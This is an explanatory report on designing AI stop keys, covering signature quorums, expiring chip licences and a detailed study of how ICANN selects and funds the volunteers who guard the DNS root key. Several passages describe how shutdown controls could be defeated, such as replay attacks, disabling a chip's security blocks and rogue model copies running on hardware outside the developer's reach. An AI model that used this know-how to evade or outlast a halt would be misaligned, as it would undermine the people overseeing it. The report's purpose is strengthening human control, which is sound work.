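# Choosing Independent and Legitimate Holders of AI Stop Keys

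## What an AI stop key is and what its holders control

An AI stop key is a cryptographic credential that lets its holder take part in authorizing a halt of an AI system or the chips it runs on. The holder, called a keyholder, may be a person or an organization. The organization that runs the system is called the operator. Calls for an AI "kill switch" became prominent in September 2026, when, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the heads of several leading AI companies backed slower development. "Kill switch" can mean anything from unplugging a server to a government order. A stop key is specifically a piece of secret data, and a machine built to check it will halt or keep running depending on what its holders sign.

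If several keyholders must act together, someone has to choose them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches, but that it remains unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified.

### Signatures and quorums

A digital signature lets a machine check where an order came from. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The software uses the private key and the message to compute a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. Forging a signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computing, and changing a single character of the message makes the test fail. A chip can therefore recognize a genuine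 order while storing only the public key, which leaves no secret on the chip for a thief to extract.

A valid signature does not show that an order is new, however. Someone who recorded yesterday's order could send it again today, which is called a replay attack. Designers prevent this by including in each message a value that never repeats, such as a counter or a large random number.

A person who holds the only private key is a single point of failure, because nobody can issue the order if the key is lost or its holder is ill or out of reach. That person is also a single point of abuse, because one bribe, threat or theft is enough to produce a valid order. Handing out copies of the key reduces the risk of failure but increases the risk of abuse, since every copy works alone. A k-of-n quorum reduces both risks by requiring any k of the n keyholders to act together. An order can still go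 out with n − k keyholders missing, and k − 1 dishonest keyholders cannot issue one by themselves.

Engineers build quorums in two main ways. With multiple signatures, the machine stores n public keys and carries out a command once it has counted k valid signatures. With secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, there is one private key and each keyholder has a share of it. For a quorum of two, the key's creator draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each keyholder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two keyholders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. One point alone doesn't narrow down the secret, because a line can be drawn from it to any number on the axis. For a quorum of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line. Rebuilding the key in one place briefly exposes it,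 so later threshold-signature schemes let k holders produce a signature without assembling the key.

This mathematics is the same whether the keyholders are five strangers or five employees of one company. It protects against the corruption or absence of a few keyholders only to the extent that they do not all fail together, so the choice of people matters as much as the number.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

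A stop command is a signed order that halts a running system, so the system keeps running if the keyholders do nothing. An expiring licence is a signed permission to run that the keyholders must keep renewing, or the system halts.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026 for the company's research computers, follows the same logic as the stop command but uses internal permissions instead of keyholders' signatures. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job using AI agents carries an identifier linking it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks the identifier with a central service. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program has the service mark the identifier as terminated, and later requests fail. The halt takes up to 35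 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily. Requests also fail if the central service goes down, but the job keeps running if the people in charge don't respond.

Expiring licences suit hardware that nobody can reliably reach. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that operates only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an operating licence for AI chips in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued that kill switches belong in the hardware because safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware it runs on will work as intended, as TechRadar reported in *The models are really devious*.

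Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked such a licence out in detail. An "off" signal may never arrive at a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place, so the design makes running depend on permission. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit throughout the chip. Each controls a simple but necessary function, such as routing data left or right, and each works independently:

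1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not run.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip sends out to an authorizer, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid for that number alone and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
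5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the logic halts until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents an old licence from being reused. Petrie put the chance that a new number matches an old licence at about one in 10²⁵ for a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years (these inputs give an even smaller chance). To free a chip from licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up roughly half a percent of a current high-end AI chip. Petrie reports no manufactured chip and warns that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use.

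The same assumptions imply two billion licences a day, too many for any committee to review one by one. Human keyholders would presumably authorize an automated service to sign licences for a set period or a set group of chips, and their real power would be to renew that authorization or let it lapse.

The length of a licence matters just as much, because the design cannot recall a licence that a block has already accepted, short of cutting the chip's power. Petrie suggested making licences valid for days, for example, so that a network failure would not disable chips in legitimate use. But the chips could then keep running for days after the keyholders refused a new licence. Nitzberg's one-minute message would shorten the wait, but it would also cause a halt whenever the connection failed for more than a minute. An operator who wants to be able to stop chips within seconds and also keep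 them running through network failures needs a stop command alongside the licence.

Whoever controls the signing keys controls the chips. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips for good. Petrie proposes a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft, and encrypted backups in several places to guard against destruction. The paper leaves open who the independent parties should be. A footnote puts authorization decisions out of scope and suggests two candidates, domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement.

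Either kind of key works only on machines built to check it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that a developer's own shutdown of a model fails when copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. Older chips without security blocks would run such a copy no matter what the keyholders signed.

### Wrongful and missed stops

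Keyholders can fail in two ways. A wrongful stop is a halt ordered without good cause, through collusion, coercion, deception or error. A missed stop occurs when a halt is needed but too few keyholders can or will act. With expiring licences, the system can also stop without an order, causing the same harm as a wrongful stop, if keyholders who want it to run fail to renew the licence in time.

| | Stop command | Expiring licence |
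|---|---|---|
| Keyholders do nothing | The system keeps running | The system halts when the licence runs out |
| Wrongful stop | A quorum signs an order without good cause | Too few keyholders renew, though the system is safe |
| Missed stop | Too few keyholders sign in time | A quorum goes on renewing, though the system is dangerous |
| Delay before the halt | Time to gather signatures and deliver the order | Up to the time left on the last licence |

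The number of keyholders needed to stop an AI therefore depends on the design. Under a four-of-five rule, four keyholders must agree to issue a stop command, but a licence lapses if two withhold their signatures.

Wrongful stops do more harm as more work depends on AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and that using a switch too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause economic harm. Stops can also be missed, even without sabotage. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and weaken their competitive position.

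Some evidence suggests that people more often lack the legal authority to stop an AI system than the technical means. The legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80 percent of them, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. Because nobody had a usable stop in these cases, they don't show how often keyholders with a working key would fail to use it.

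Stopping an AI system may call for a smaller quorum of keyholders than restarting it. A stop is urgent, and keyholders will often have to decide on partial information. The harm from a mistaken halt of a few hours can usually be repaired, though perhaps not in a hospital or a power grid. Keyholders have time to investigate before a restart, and a mistaken restart brings the danger back. But a small group could switch a system off for bad reasons, and a minority could then keep it off by refusing to approve the restart.

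Legislative proposals for government stop orders also tend to make stopping easier than resuming, although they set no quorum. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, a company's petition against a stop order does not suspend the order, and the petition counts as refused if officials do not respond within five days. Building this difference into hardware would take extra work, because a security block like Petrie's cannot distinguish a routine renewal from a restart after an emergency. Both arrive as a valid licence. A stricter rule for resuming would have to be enforced by the signing service or through separate keys for renewals and restarts.

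### The internet's root key

The most instructive comparison for choosing keyholders is the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, so that a computer looking up a name can detect a forged answer. Each level of the naming hierarchy authenticates the keys of the level below, and the chain of trust begins with one key pair at the top, the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, keeps the private half in tamper-resistant devices and uses it at formal key ceremonies to sign the working keys for the months ahead. Outside volunteers, whom ICANN selects and calls trusted community representatives (TCRs), help guard it. The *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, published by IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, provides for 14 crypto officers and seven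 recovery key share holders. Each crypto officer holds the key to a deposit box containing access cards and attends one or two scheduled ceremonies a year to help activate the device. Recovery key share holders keep smart cards needed to restore the root key from backup after a disaster. TCRs differ from stop key holders mainly in timing, because they normally use their credentials on a schedule, while stop key holders would have to act in an emergency. But every TCR must be on standby to attend a ceremony at short notice, and the recovery key share holders serve mainly for emergencies.

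### Who can stop a frontier system in late 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) and no state had announced giving a stop key to an outsider. The existing controls are internal. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, in which a person or a monitoring system triggers the stop and no outside party has to approve it. Under a separate OpenAI rule, the company expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. As with the expiring licence, the activity is meant to stop by default. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most AI labs have their own ways of shutting down their systems and lawmakers may need to make such means mandatory.

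Proposals for outside oversight have so far focused on access and legal powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that independent experts work inside AI companies with an employee's access, and that a regulator be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These experts could see and report a danger but would hold no credential for halting the system.

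Governments are asking for the power to order a stop, which is different from holding a key. An official who orders a stop needs someone at the company to carry it out, whereas a quorum of keyholders can act on the machine directly. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out a plan that would let California officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The plan is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The order would take effect at once, pending court review, and officials would lift it when the imminent danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). California does not have this power yet, and the plan needs legislation. The British government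 rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

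## How ICANN chooses the people who guard the internet's root key

No AI developer has yet announced an outside keyholder, but ICANN has been choosing them since 2010, when it was preparing to sign the root of the domain name system for the first time. ICANN called for volunteers that spring, hoping their presence would make internet users more confident in the new signatures. It treated the initial appointments as provisional until the first key ceremony had gone well. ICANN now has 21 of these volunteers, called trusted community representatives (TCRs).

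### What each representative holds

The devices that store the root key are at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The key's operator is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate that uses ICANN's staff and buildings. The quorums below come from PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

| Group | What each member holds | Quorum | What the quorum helps to do |
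|---|---|---|---|
| Seven crypto officers for Culpeper | Metal key to a deposit box at the facility | 3 of 7 | Activate a device so that it can sign |
| Seven crypto officers for El Segundo | Metal key to a deposit box at the facility | 3 of 7 | Activate a device so that it can sign |
| Seven recovery key share holders | Smart card, kept wherever the holder chooses | 5 of 7 | Restore the root key from an encrypted backup |

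Each crypto officer has a deposit box containing smart cards in a tamper-evident bag. Before anyone can use the cards, two of the operator's staff must enter the safe room together, and two more must unlock the devices and the boxes. Three crypto officers must be present before any box can be opened. They then insert their cards into the device one after another and enter a PIN. Signing therefore takes at least seven people, and neither the staff nor the crypto officers can do it alone. Between ceremonies the cards stay in ICANN's building, where only locks, cameras and sealed bags protect them from the staff.

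Recovery key share holders take away cards containing shares of the key that encrypts the backup. ICANN keeps the encrypted backup, and three staff members must act together to reach it. Five share holders who conspired would have enough shares to decrypt the backup, but they would still need to obtain it.

A routine ceremony needs only three of its seven holders, so it can go ahead if four are absent. Recovering the backup takes five of seven cards. The higher threshold makes it harder to misuse cards that are out of ICANN's sight, but the loss of three cards would make the backup useless.

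PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5 percent of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to act would be below one in a million. On that assumption, the chance that enough volunteers would be dishonest is about one in 270 for crypto officers (at least three of seven) and about one in 166,000 for share holders (at least five of seven). The odds fall below one in a million only because several staff members would also have to be dishonest.

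But the calculation assumes that each person turns dishonest independently of the others, and the staff share an employer. If the operator itself decided to misuse the key, its staff would act together, and only the crypto officers would be left to prevent it. An AI developer that counted its own employees toward a quorum would overestimate its safeguards for the same reason.

### From statement of interest to first ceremony

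A candidate starts by sending in a statement of interest, which explains how he or she meets the selection criteria. Anyone may send one at any time, and IANA keeps it on file. When a seat falls vacant, staff compare the statements on file with seven criteria. A candidate should:

1. have integrity, objectivity and intelligence, and be known for good judgment and an open mind;
2. understand the domain name system and how DNSSEC operations could affect internet users worldwide;
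3. add to the group's cultural and geographic diversity, as far as the other criteria allow;
4. know how the internet's institutions work, from domain and address registries to technical standards, policy-making and the law, and know its many kinds of users;
5. be willing to serve without pay;
6. speak and write English;
7. come from outside the organizations that manage the root zone, which are ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file.

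Only the last three are easy to check, so ICANN has wide discretion over the rest. IANA does not treat strong technical knowledge as the main factor, and it accepts people who are committed to learning what the role requires.

In 2010, the ban on affiliates also covered the US Department of Commerce, because the US government still had stewardship of the root. That stewardship ended in 2016 (IANA *News*, 2026), and the current criteria no longer mention the department. The ban has never covered organizations that merely depend on the root. For example, Masato Minda, one of the first crypto officers, worked for the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. An equivalent rule for stop keys would exclude the developer's staff but admit its customers, who might lose a great deal if the AI were halted.

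ICANN staff look for candidates who will make the representatives diverse as a group in geography, culture, skills, experience and perspective. The best candidate for a vacancy therefore depends on who the other representatives are, so a simple ranking of applicants would not work. The same reasoning applies to stop keys, since one government could put pressure on all seven keyholders if they came from the same country, however excellent each of them was.

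When a seat becomes vacant, ICANN evaluates candidates in two stages, an initial evaluation and a comprehensive one. It also aims to keep about ten backups, who must meet the same requirements as active members and be ready to take over a seat immediately.

Successful candidates have provisional status while ICANN's human resources department and outside firms check their backgrounds. The check goes back at least three years and covers past employment, professional references, the candidate's most relevant degree and, where national law allows, credit and financial records. Candidates must also prove their identity in person with a document such as a passport. PTI may reject someone for false statements, very poor references or signs of financial irresponsibility. PTI's published list of checks does not include investments or ties to governments, although the actual checks may go further.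 Both would matter for a stop key. For example, a keyholder with shares in an AI company would lose money by halting its systems.

Candidates who pass sign an agreement and a declaration, and ICANN publishes their names and countries of residence. A retiring crypto officer attends one last key ceremony to hand over the credentials to the new officer. A new share holder also receives the card at a ceremony, either from a predecessor or when ICANN issues new cards.

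After their appointment, all representatives go through a new background check every five years, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Share holders must also show each year that their card and its sealed bag are safe, and bring the card to a ceremony every five years for testing or updating. Stop keys would need similar checks because their holders might go years without using them, and a lost or broken credential could otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.

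### The 2010 round

The first selection was much quicker. Minda applied just before the deadline of April 23, 2010, and learned on May 26 that he had been selected. Minda (民田, 2010) described the process in *TCRと私* ("TCRs and Me"), his slides for a meeting of Japanese network engineers. Applicants wrote about themselves, named three or four referees and said which role they wanted. ICANN then had Minda sign a declaration that he had not been involved in any crime for 15 years and was not on trial. It asked his referees how long they had known him and had them rate his suitability from one to ten. By this account, ICANN relied heavily on applicants' own word and on referees they had picked.

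*DNS root key management*, by Dmitry Burkov, lists how many people applied from each region. Burkov was another of the first crypto officers, though he saw the job mainly as witnessing. He used the regions of the five registries that hand out internet addresses, and the last column of the table below groups the November 2026 members the same way.

| Region (registry) | Applicants, 2010 | Active seats, 2010 | Success rate | Active seats, November 2026 |
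|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (AfriNIC) | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific (APNIC) | 12 | 4 | 33% | 5 |
| North America (ARIN) | 20 | 5 | 25% | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean (LACNIC) | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| Europe, Middle East and Central Asia (RIPE) | 20 | 6 | 30% | 7 |
| Total | 61 | 21 | 34% | 21 |

Burkov also counted three backups from the LACNIC region, which would make six people selected from only five applicants. He probably included Rudolph Daniel, a backup from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. ARIN serves that country, but Burkov's totals only add up if he counted Daniel under LACNIC. Sources also differ on the group's size. IANA now gives it as 35, but its *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) names 21 active members and 13 backups, a total of 34.

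Even so, the pattern fits a policy of geographic balance. Applicants from Africa and Latin America were at least twice as likely to get an active seat as those from North America or Europe. The numbers are very small, however. ICANN gave active seats to three of the four African applicants and made the fourth a backup, so it turned away nobody from the continent. An organization that insists on geographic balance but attracts few applicants from some regions has little choice about whom to appoint there. Anyone appointing stop key holders on the same principle would need to recruit actively in those regions before selecting.

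ICANN said in June 2010 that it intended to publish its precise selection method before the signed root went into use that July. The applicant numbers alone do not show how ICANN weighed region against the other criteria.

### The roster in November 2026

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* listed 21 active members from 17 countries in November 2026. Three were listed under the United States, two each under Sweden and the Czech Republic, and one under each of the other 14 countries.

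For security, the spread of countries within each group matters more than the total number of countries represented. The seven crypto officers for Culpeper are from seven different countries, as are the seven for El Segundo. Two of the seven share holders are listed under the United States. No country therefore has enough members for a quorum in any of the three groups. The two American share holders also couldn't block a recovery by staying away, although all five of the others would then have to take part.

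The roster gives a two-letter country code for each person without defining it. Under IANA's selection rules, ICANN publishes each member's country of residence, so the codes should show where people live, not their nationality. An American living in Chile would be listed under Chile. Residence is a reasonable guide to whose police and courts can easily reach a keyholder. But a government can also put pressure on its citizens abroad, through their passports or their relatives at home, and readers can't tell from the roster how many members any government could reach that way.

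The backups are less varied. Five of the 12 are listed under the United States and three under the Netherlands, and none comes from Latin America or the Caribbean. In November 2025, ICANN appointed eight new representatives from four continents, four of them listed under the United States. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) described the eight as a diverse global group. One of those four, Lodrina Cherne, already has an active seat, previously held by someone else listed under the United States.

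This matters because backups tend to become active members. Of the 13 backups chosen in 2010, eight now hold active seats and two more held one before retiring. If ICANN filled seats from the present pool without regard to region, the active group would become more American and Dutch. To replace a Brazilian or Chilean officer with someone from the same region, ICANN would have to return to the statements on file and vet a new candidate. An organization that wants diverse keyholders needs diverse reserves too, especially if it may have to replace someone quickly.

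### How seats change hands

Crypto officers have no fixed term, but ICANN may retire them after they have served more than five years. It retires at most one at each scheduled ceremony, and none if it is already replacing an officer who resigned. When several officers are eligible, the longest-serving goes first. If they have served equally long, ICANN keeps those who have attended more ceremonies, then those who have attended more recently, and finally considers which replacement would most improve diversity. ICANN may also dismiss an officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year. Officers who resign must stay on until a successor takes over, and those retired for long service may apply to become backups.

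Recovery key share holders have no term limit. This conflicts with PTI's practice statement, which provides for "limited terms" in both roles.

Limiting retirements to one per ceremony preserves experience and makes the group harder to capture. ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to its *Inside the Room* (2026), so replacing all 14 crypto officers through retirement would take about three and a half years. An operator that wanted to install three compliant officers at one facility would need three ceremonies there, and outsiders would see each new name on the roster. The rule offers less protection if several officers resign at once.

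Turnover began slowly. After a public consultation, ICANN announced in 2014 that it would introduce term limits and rotation (Davies, 2014, *IANA Update to the ccNSO*), but ten of the 14 original crypto officers were still serving at the start of 2022. Nine of those ten have since left. The last, Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius, has served for 16 years and would be next to retire under the longest-serving rule, although ICANN decides the timing.

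Four of the original 21 members still serve: Moonesamy and the share holders Ondřej Surý, Jiankang Yao and Bevil Wooding. As expected, most are share holders, since only crypto officers face retirement. Eight former backups have since joined them, so 12 of the 21 people now in active seats were selected in 2010, in a process that took about a month.

### ICANN's control over the process

ICANN runs every stage of the selection. Its staff judge the statements, arrange the background checks, fill the seats and decide when officers retire. The published procedure does not require an outside body to confirm appointments. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives writes the practice statement and decides which amendments are important enough to announce in advance. In a declared disaster, PTI's management may approve exceptions to the normal controls if it documents them. An independent accounting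 firm audits the operation every year, but the audit can only show whether PTI followed its procedures, not whether ICANN picked the right people.

IANA also keeps secret who is under consideration, who recommended them and what staff said about them, unless both sides explicitly agree to disclosure. This secrecy spares rejected candidates embarrassment and may encourage frank references. But outsiders cannot compare the people ICANN chose with those it turned down, so they cannot tell whether it passed over strong candidates who might have been difficult to work with.

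ICANN has little to gain from choosing compliant people, because the representatives' normal task is to help it do something it already wants to do. An AI developer, by contrast, would have a reason to prefer people who were unlikely to act, because its keyholders might one day have to halt a profitable system against its wishes. ICANN's criteria, backup pool and gradual rotation could be adapted for stop keys fairly easily, but it would be much safer for someone other than the developer to choose the keyholders.

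Both facilities are in the United States, which also limits the representatives' independence. ICANN scheduled its April 2026 ceremony for Culpeper (Foley, 2025, *KSK Ceremony 61*) and its August ceremony for El Segundo (Foley, 2026). Representatives from abroad must keep their travel documents valid, including a US visa if they need one, so the US government could prevent a quorum from meeting by refusing entry to enough of them. US courts also have jurisdiction over the buildings and the devices inside.

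George Michaelson, an Australian crypto officer, asked ICANN in April 2025 to review possible locations for the key facilities outside the United States, and suggested Geneva or Singapore (ICANN, *Public Comment*, 2025). He made the request during a regular review of how PTI manages the root zone. ICANN (2025) presented four final recommendations that July, none of which concerned the location of the facilities. Its board approved all four that September, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

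Stop key holders might not have to travel, because they could sign digitally from anywhere. Signing remotely would avoid the problem of crossing borders and save time in an emergency. But a keyholder who signs alone at home lacks the protection of a root key ceremony, where witnesses and usually a public livestream make it difficult to threaten or impersonate a representative unnoticed.

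## Independence of keyholders: affiliation, pay, tenure and removal

ICANN protects the independence of its representatives mainly by refusing anyone from the organizations that manage the root zone. But a person who works elsewhere can still have reasons to please the operator, such as a consulting contract, shares or the hope of a job. A keyholder is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in a halt can reward or punish them for how they use the key. Six questions help to check this:

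1. Employer: who employs the keyholder, and does that employer sell to, buy from or compete with the operator?
2. Equity and funding: does the keyholder own shares in an AI company or rely on its grants?
3. Nationality and jurisdiction: which governments can arrest the keyholder, seize the key or put pressure on relatives?
4. Career prospects: would ordering a halt cost the keyholder future jobs or clients?
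5. Pay: who covers the keyholder's time and expenses, and can the payer stop?
6. Removal: who can end the appointment, on what grounds and how quickly?

An appointing body can check most of a keyholder's affiliations using contracts, share records and passports. Career prospects are harder to check, because a job offer that may come in three years leaves no record today. The body can instead forbid keyholders to work for the operator for some years after they leave the role.

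Financial ties can bias a keyholder for or against a halt. A keyholder with shares in the operator might refuse to sign a justified halt, while one with shares in a rival might sign an unjustified one.

### The 2014 consultation

From 2010, ICANN's trusted community representatives served without pay and covered their own flights and hotels. ICANN explained in a 2014 consultation paper, *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, that this was meant to ensure their independence from ICANN. It asked whether the representatives were creating trust, whether there were enough of them, whether they should have to attend a minimum number of ceremonies and whether it should rotate them. It also asked whether they should keep paying their own costs, whether reimbursement would make them less independent, and whether to limit who could provide the money.

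ICANN's archive holds replies from 16 individuals and from the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary internet users within ICANN. At least 14 of the individuals wanted or accepted having someone cover the representatives' expenses. Eleven of the 16 were representatives or backups themselves, so they had both first-hand knowledge and a financial stake.

In *Comments on the role of Trusted Community Representatives*, Lewis (2014) compared crypto officers like himself with the firm ICANN paid to audit the ceremonies, since both watch the operator. He argued that if paying the auditor created no conflict of interest, neither did paying for a volunteer's plane ticket. Moonesamy (2014) made the same comparison in *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* and called the case against reimbursement insincere. In *ICANN TCR consultation*,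 Gudmundsson (2014) called that case bogus. In *Comments on TCR model*, Linton (2014), who flew 12 to 14 hours each way to Los Angeles, found it insulting.

The comparison exposes an inconsistency, but one could also resolve it by doubting the auditor's independence, since a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to offend ICANN. A better argument for reimbursement is that, unlike a salary, it leaves representatives no richer and so gives them no income to lose. Several of the people who favoured reimbursement, including Linton and Gudmundsson, opposed paying representatives for their time. Reimbursement still gives the payer some power, because a representative who can't afford the flight can't attend unless the payer pays for it.

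Self-funding was hardest on people who lived far away. Moonesamy, who is from Mauritius, could not afford to attend the February 2012 ceremony. Gudmundsson could have driven to the Virginia facility in about two hours, but said that other representatives needed up to two days to reach a ceremony. Martinez (2014) and Antoniello (2014), both Uruguayan, wrote that the rule favoured representatives living in the United States, Martinez in *Comments on the current TCR model* and Antoniello in a reply with the same title. According to Martinez, ceremonies usually had only one representative more than the minimum. Aina (2014), in *My comments on the review of the TCRs*, proposed covering costs only for people who could not afford them, especially those from developing countries.

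The rule was meant to keep representatives independent of ICANN, but it left some of them dependent on their employers. Gudmundsson pointed out that employers paid for some representatives, and that this money disappeared when the person changed jobs. Levy (2014), in *A response to: Trusted Community Representation for Root KSK*, noted that many representatives had said their original funding was no longer available.

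Poor attendance also weakened security. At each ceremony, crypto officers check that nobody has tampered with the bags holding their access cards. Kolkman (2014), in *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, calculated that at least five of the seven officers must check, because someone who wants to misuse the root key needs three officers' cards. If five officers find their bags intact, an intruder can have opened at most two. For any quorum of k out of n, at least n − k + 1 keyholders must check. ICANN aimed to have four officers at each ceremony, which left three bags unchecked, as many as an intruder would need. Kolkman warned that tampering could go unnoticed for a year if the same three officers missed two ceremonies in a row.

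### Who should pay, and who may complain

Respondents disagreed most about where the money should come from. Linton and Gudmundsson thought ICANN should pay, if necessary through an outside body that handled the paperwork. Levy was uneasy about any funding but thought it unwise to expect volunteers to pay for themselves. He wanted the money to come from outside ICANN, with public accounts, and no company was to know which representative it was supporting. Daniel (2014), in *Dnssec public comment*, suggested funding from an international body such as UNESCO. Reid (2014), in *Comments on TCR Review*, warned that a single source of money would be a single point of failure and preferred a mix of employers, ICANN and others.

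ALAC's members could not agree on funding in *At-Large Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing* (2014). Some wanted to keep self-funding, while others wanted an independent external fund with limits on who could contribute. *Funding for TCRs* (McTim, 2014) also favoured arm's-length funding. Both McTim and ALAC's statement cited the Independent Objector as a model. ICANN funded this official but did not interfere in the official's decisions.

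Moonesamy raised a problem that no funding rule would solve. ICANN expected crypto officers to assess its work candidly, but it could take adverse action against an officer whose assessment it disliked. Moonesamy knew of no mechanism for judging whether representatives were doing their job well, so an officer accused of poor work would have had no agreed standard to appeal to. By January 2014, ICANN had not removed anyone for lack of integrity, a conflicting role or inability to serve. Moonesamy still holds a seat 12 years after writing this, which is mildly reassuring, but one case is weak evidence of how an operator would treat a keyholder who had cost it a great deal of money.

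Others complained that the process was opaque. In *belated comments regarding the management of the TCR pool*, Manning (2014) reported applying in 2010 and hearing the result only after the first ceremony.

### What ICANN changed

ICANN published its report on the replies in June 2014 (Chy, *Report of Public Comments*, 2014). IANA's *Changes to TCR selection process* (2017) lists the report's four conclusions: offer travel support on request, introduce term limits and a way to select new representatives, define a minimum level of participation, and increase the number of representatives who can serve at each ceremony. Existing representatives got travel support in 2014, but ICANN didn't introduce its retirement process until 2017. The increase in numbers still needed a technical solution that year, and each facility still has seven crypto officers.

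Under IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, ICANN pays for an economy flight, a hotel, up to $200 of visa costs and a $300 stipend for expenses such as meals and taxis. Representatives may decline and pay for themselves. Those who accept must let ICANN's travel staff arrange the trip, because ICANN does not reimburse tickets that people book on their own. ICANN therefore solved the cost problem without the arm's-length fund that several people had proposed.

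The original representatives had signed up for one year and expected ICANN to replace them more often than it did. Linton thought rotation would prevent complacency, and Reid and Gudmundsson suggested terms of five to seven years. Aina doubted rotation was a good idea and thought ICANN's staff might one day run the ceremonies without representatives.

A fixed term would protect independence better than ICANN's rule, which lets it decide when to retire officers who have served more than five years. Renewable terms give a keyholder who wants another term a reason to please whoever grants it. For a stop key, staggered single terms of five to seven years would avoid both problems and ensure that experienced keyholders always remained.

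Removal also needs clear grounds. Lewis and Eklund Löwinder (2014, *In response to public consultation*) both complained that ICANN had no provision for removing someone who repeatedly failed to attend. Gudmundsson suggested that anyone unable to attend three ceremonies in a row should resign or be removed. ICANN now requires keyholders to attend at least one ceremony a year, which is easy to verify, but ICANN enforces the rule itself. A stop key scheme could use a similar test and have an outside body apply it. It could also suspend all removals once a keyholder has formally asked for a halt, so that the operator could not remove its critics during a dispute.

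### How a ban on payment narrows the pool

Reid argued that self-funding artificially limited the pool of candidates, and Neylon (2014), in *Covering Costs*, called the barrier purely economic. Suppose, for example, that 60 people are qualified to hold a key, and half live near the facility and half far away. If 80 percent of the nearby group can pay their own way but only 20 percent of the distant group can, 24 nearby and six distant candidates remain. The distant share falls from a half to a fifth, and seven keyholders drawn at random would include an average of 1.4 distant members instead of 3.5.

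The appointing body can reserve seats for distant regions, but it must then choose from six people instead of 30 and may have to accept weaker candidates or ones with a sponsor. A rule that removes one source of influence can therefore make keyholders more likely to share an employer, a country or a social class, and so more likely to fail together.

The shortage of African applicants in 2010 is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, since there may have been other reasons, such as how widely ICANN advertised the role. Africa has no more active seats now than when representatives paid for their own travel. ICANN was already balancing regions then, so travel support probably improved attendance more than it changed the group's composition.

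Holders of stop keys would need pay as well as travel expenses, because they would have to be reachable at short notice, keep up with the systems they might halt and perhaps turn down other work. Without pay, only people who were wealthy, retired or sponsored could serve. A fund that all AI developers had to contribute to but none of them ran could pay each keyholder a fee fixed in advance for the whole term, so that a developer angry about a halt could not cut it.

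### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

Two leading AI companies already have bodies meant to restrain them, although neither body holds a stop key. Anthropic described the first in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a growing number of the company's directors, rising to a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers cannot simply remove a trustee who opposes them.

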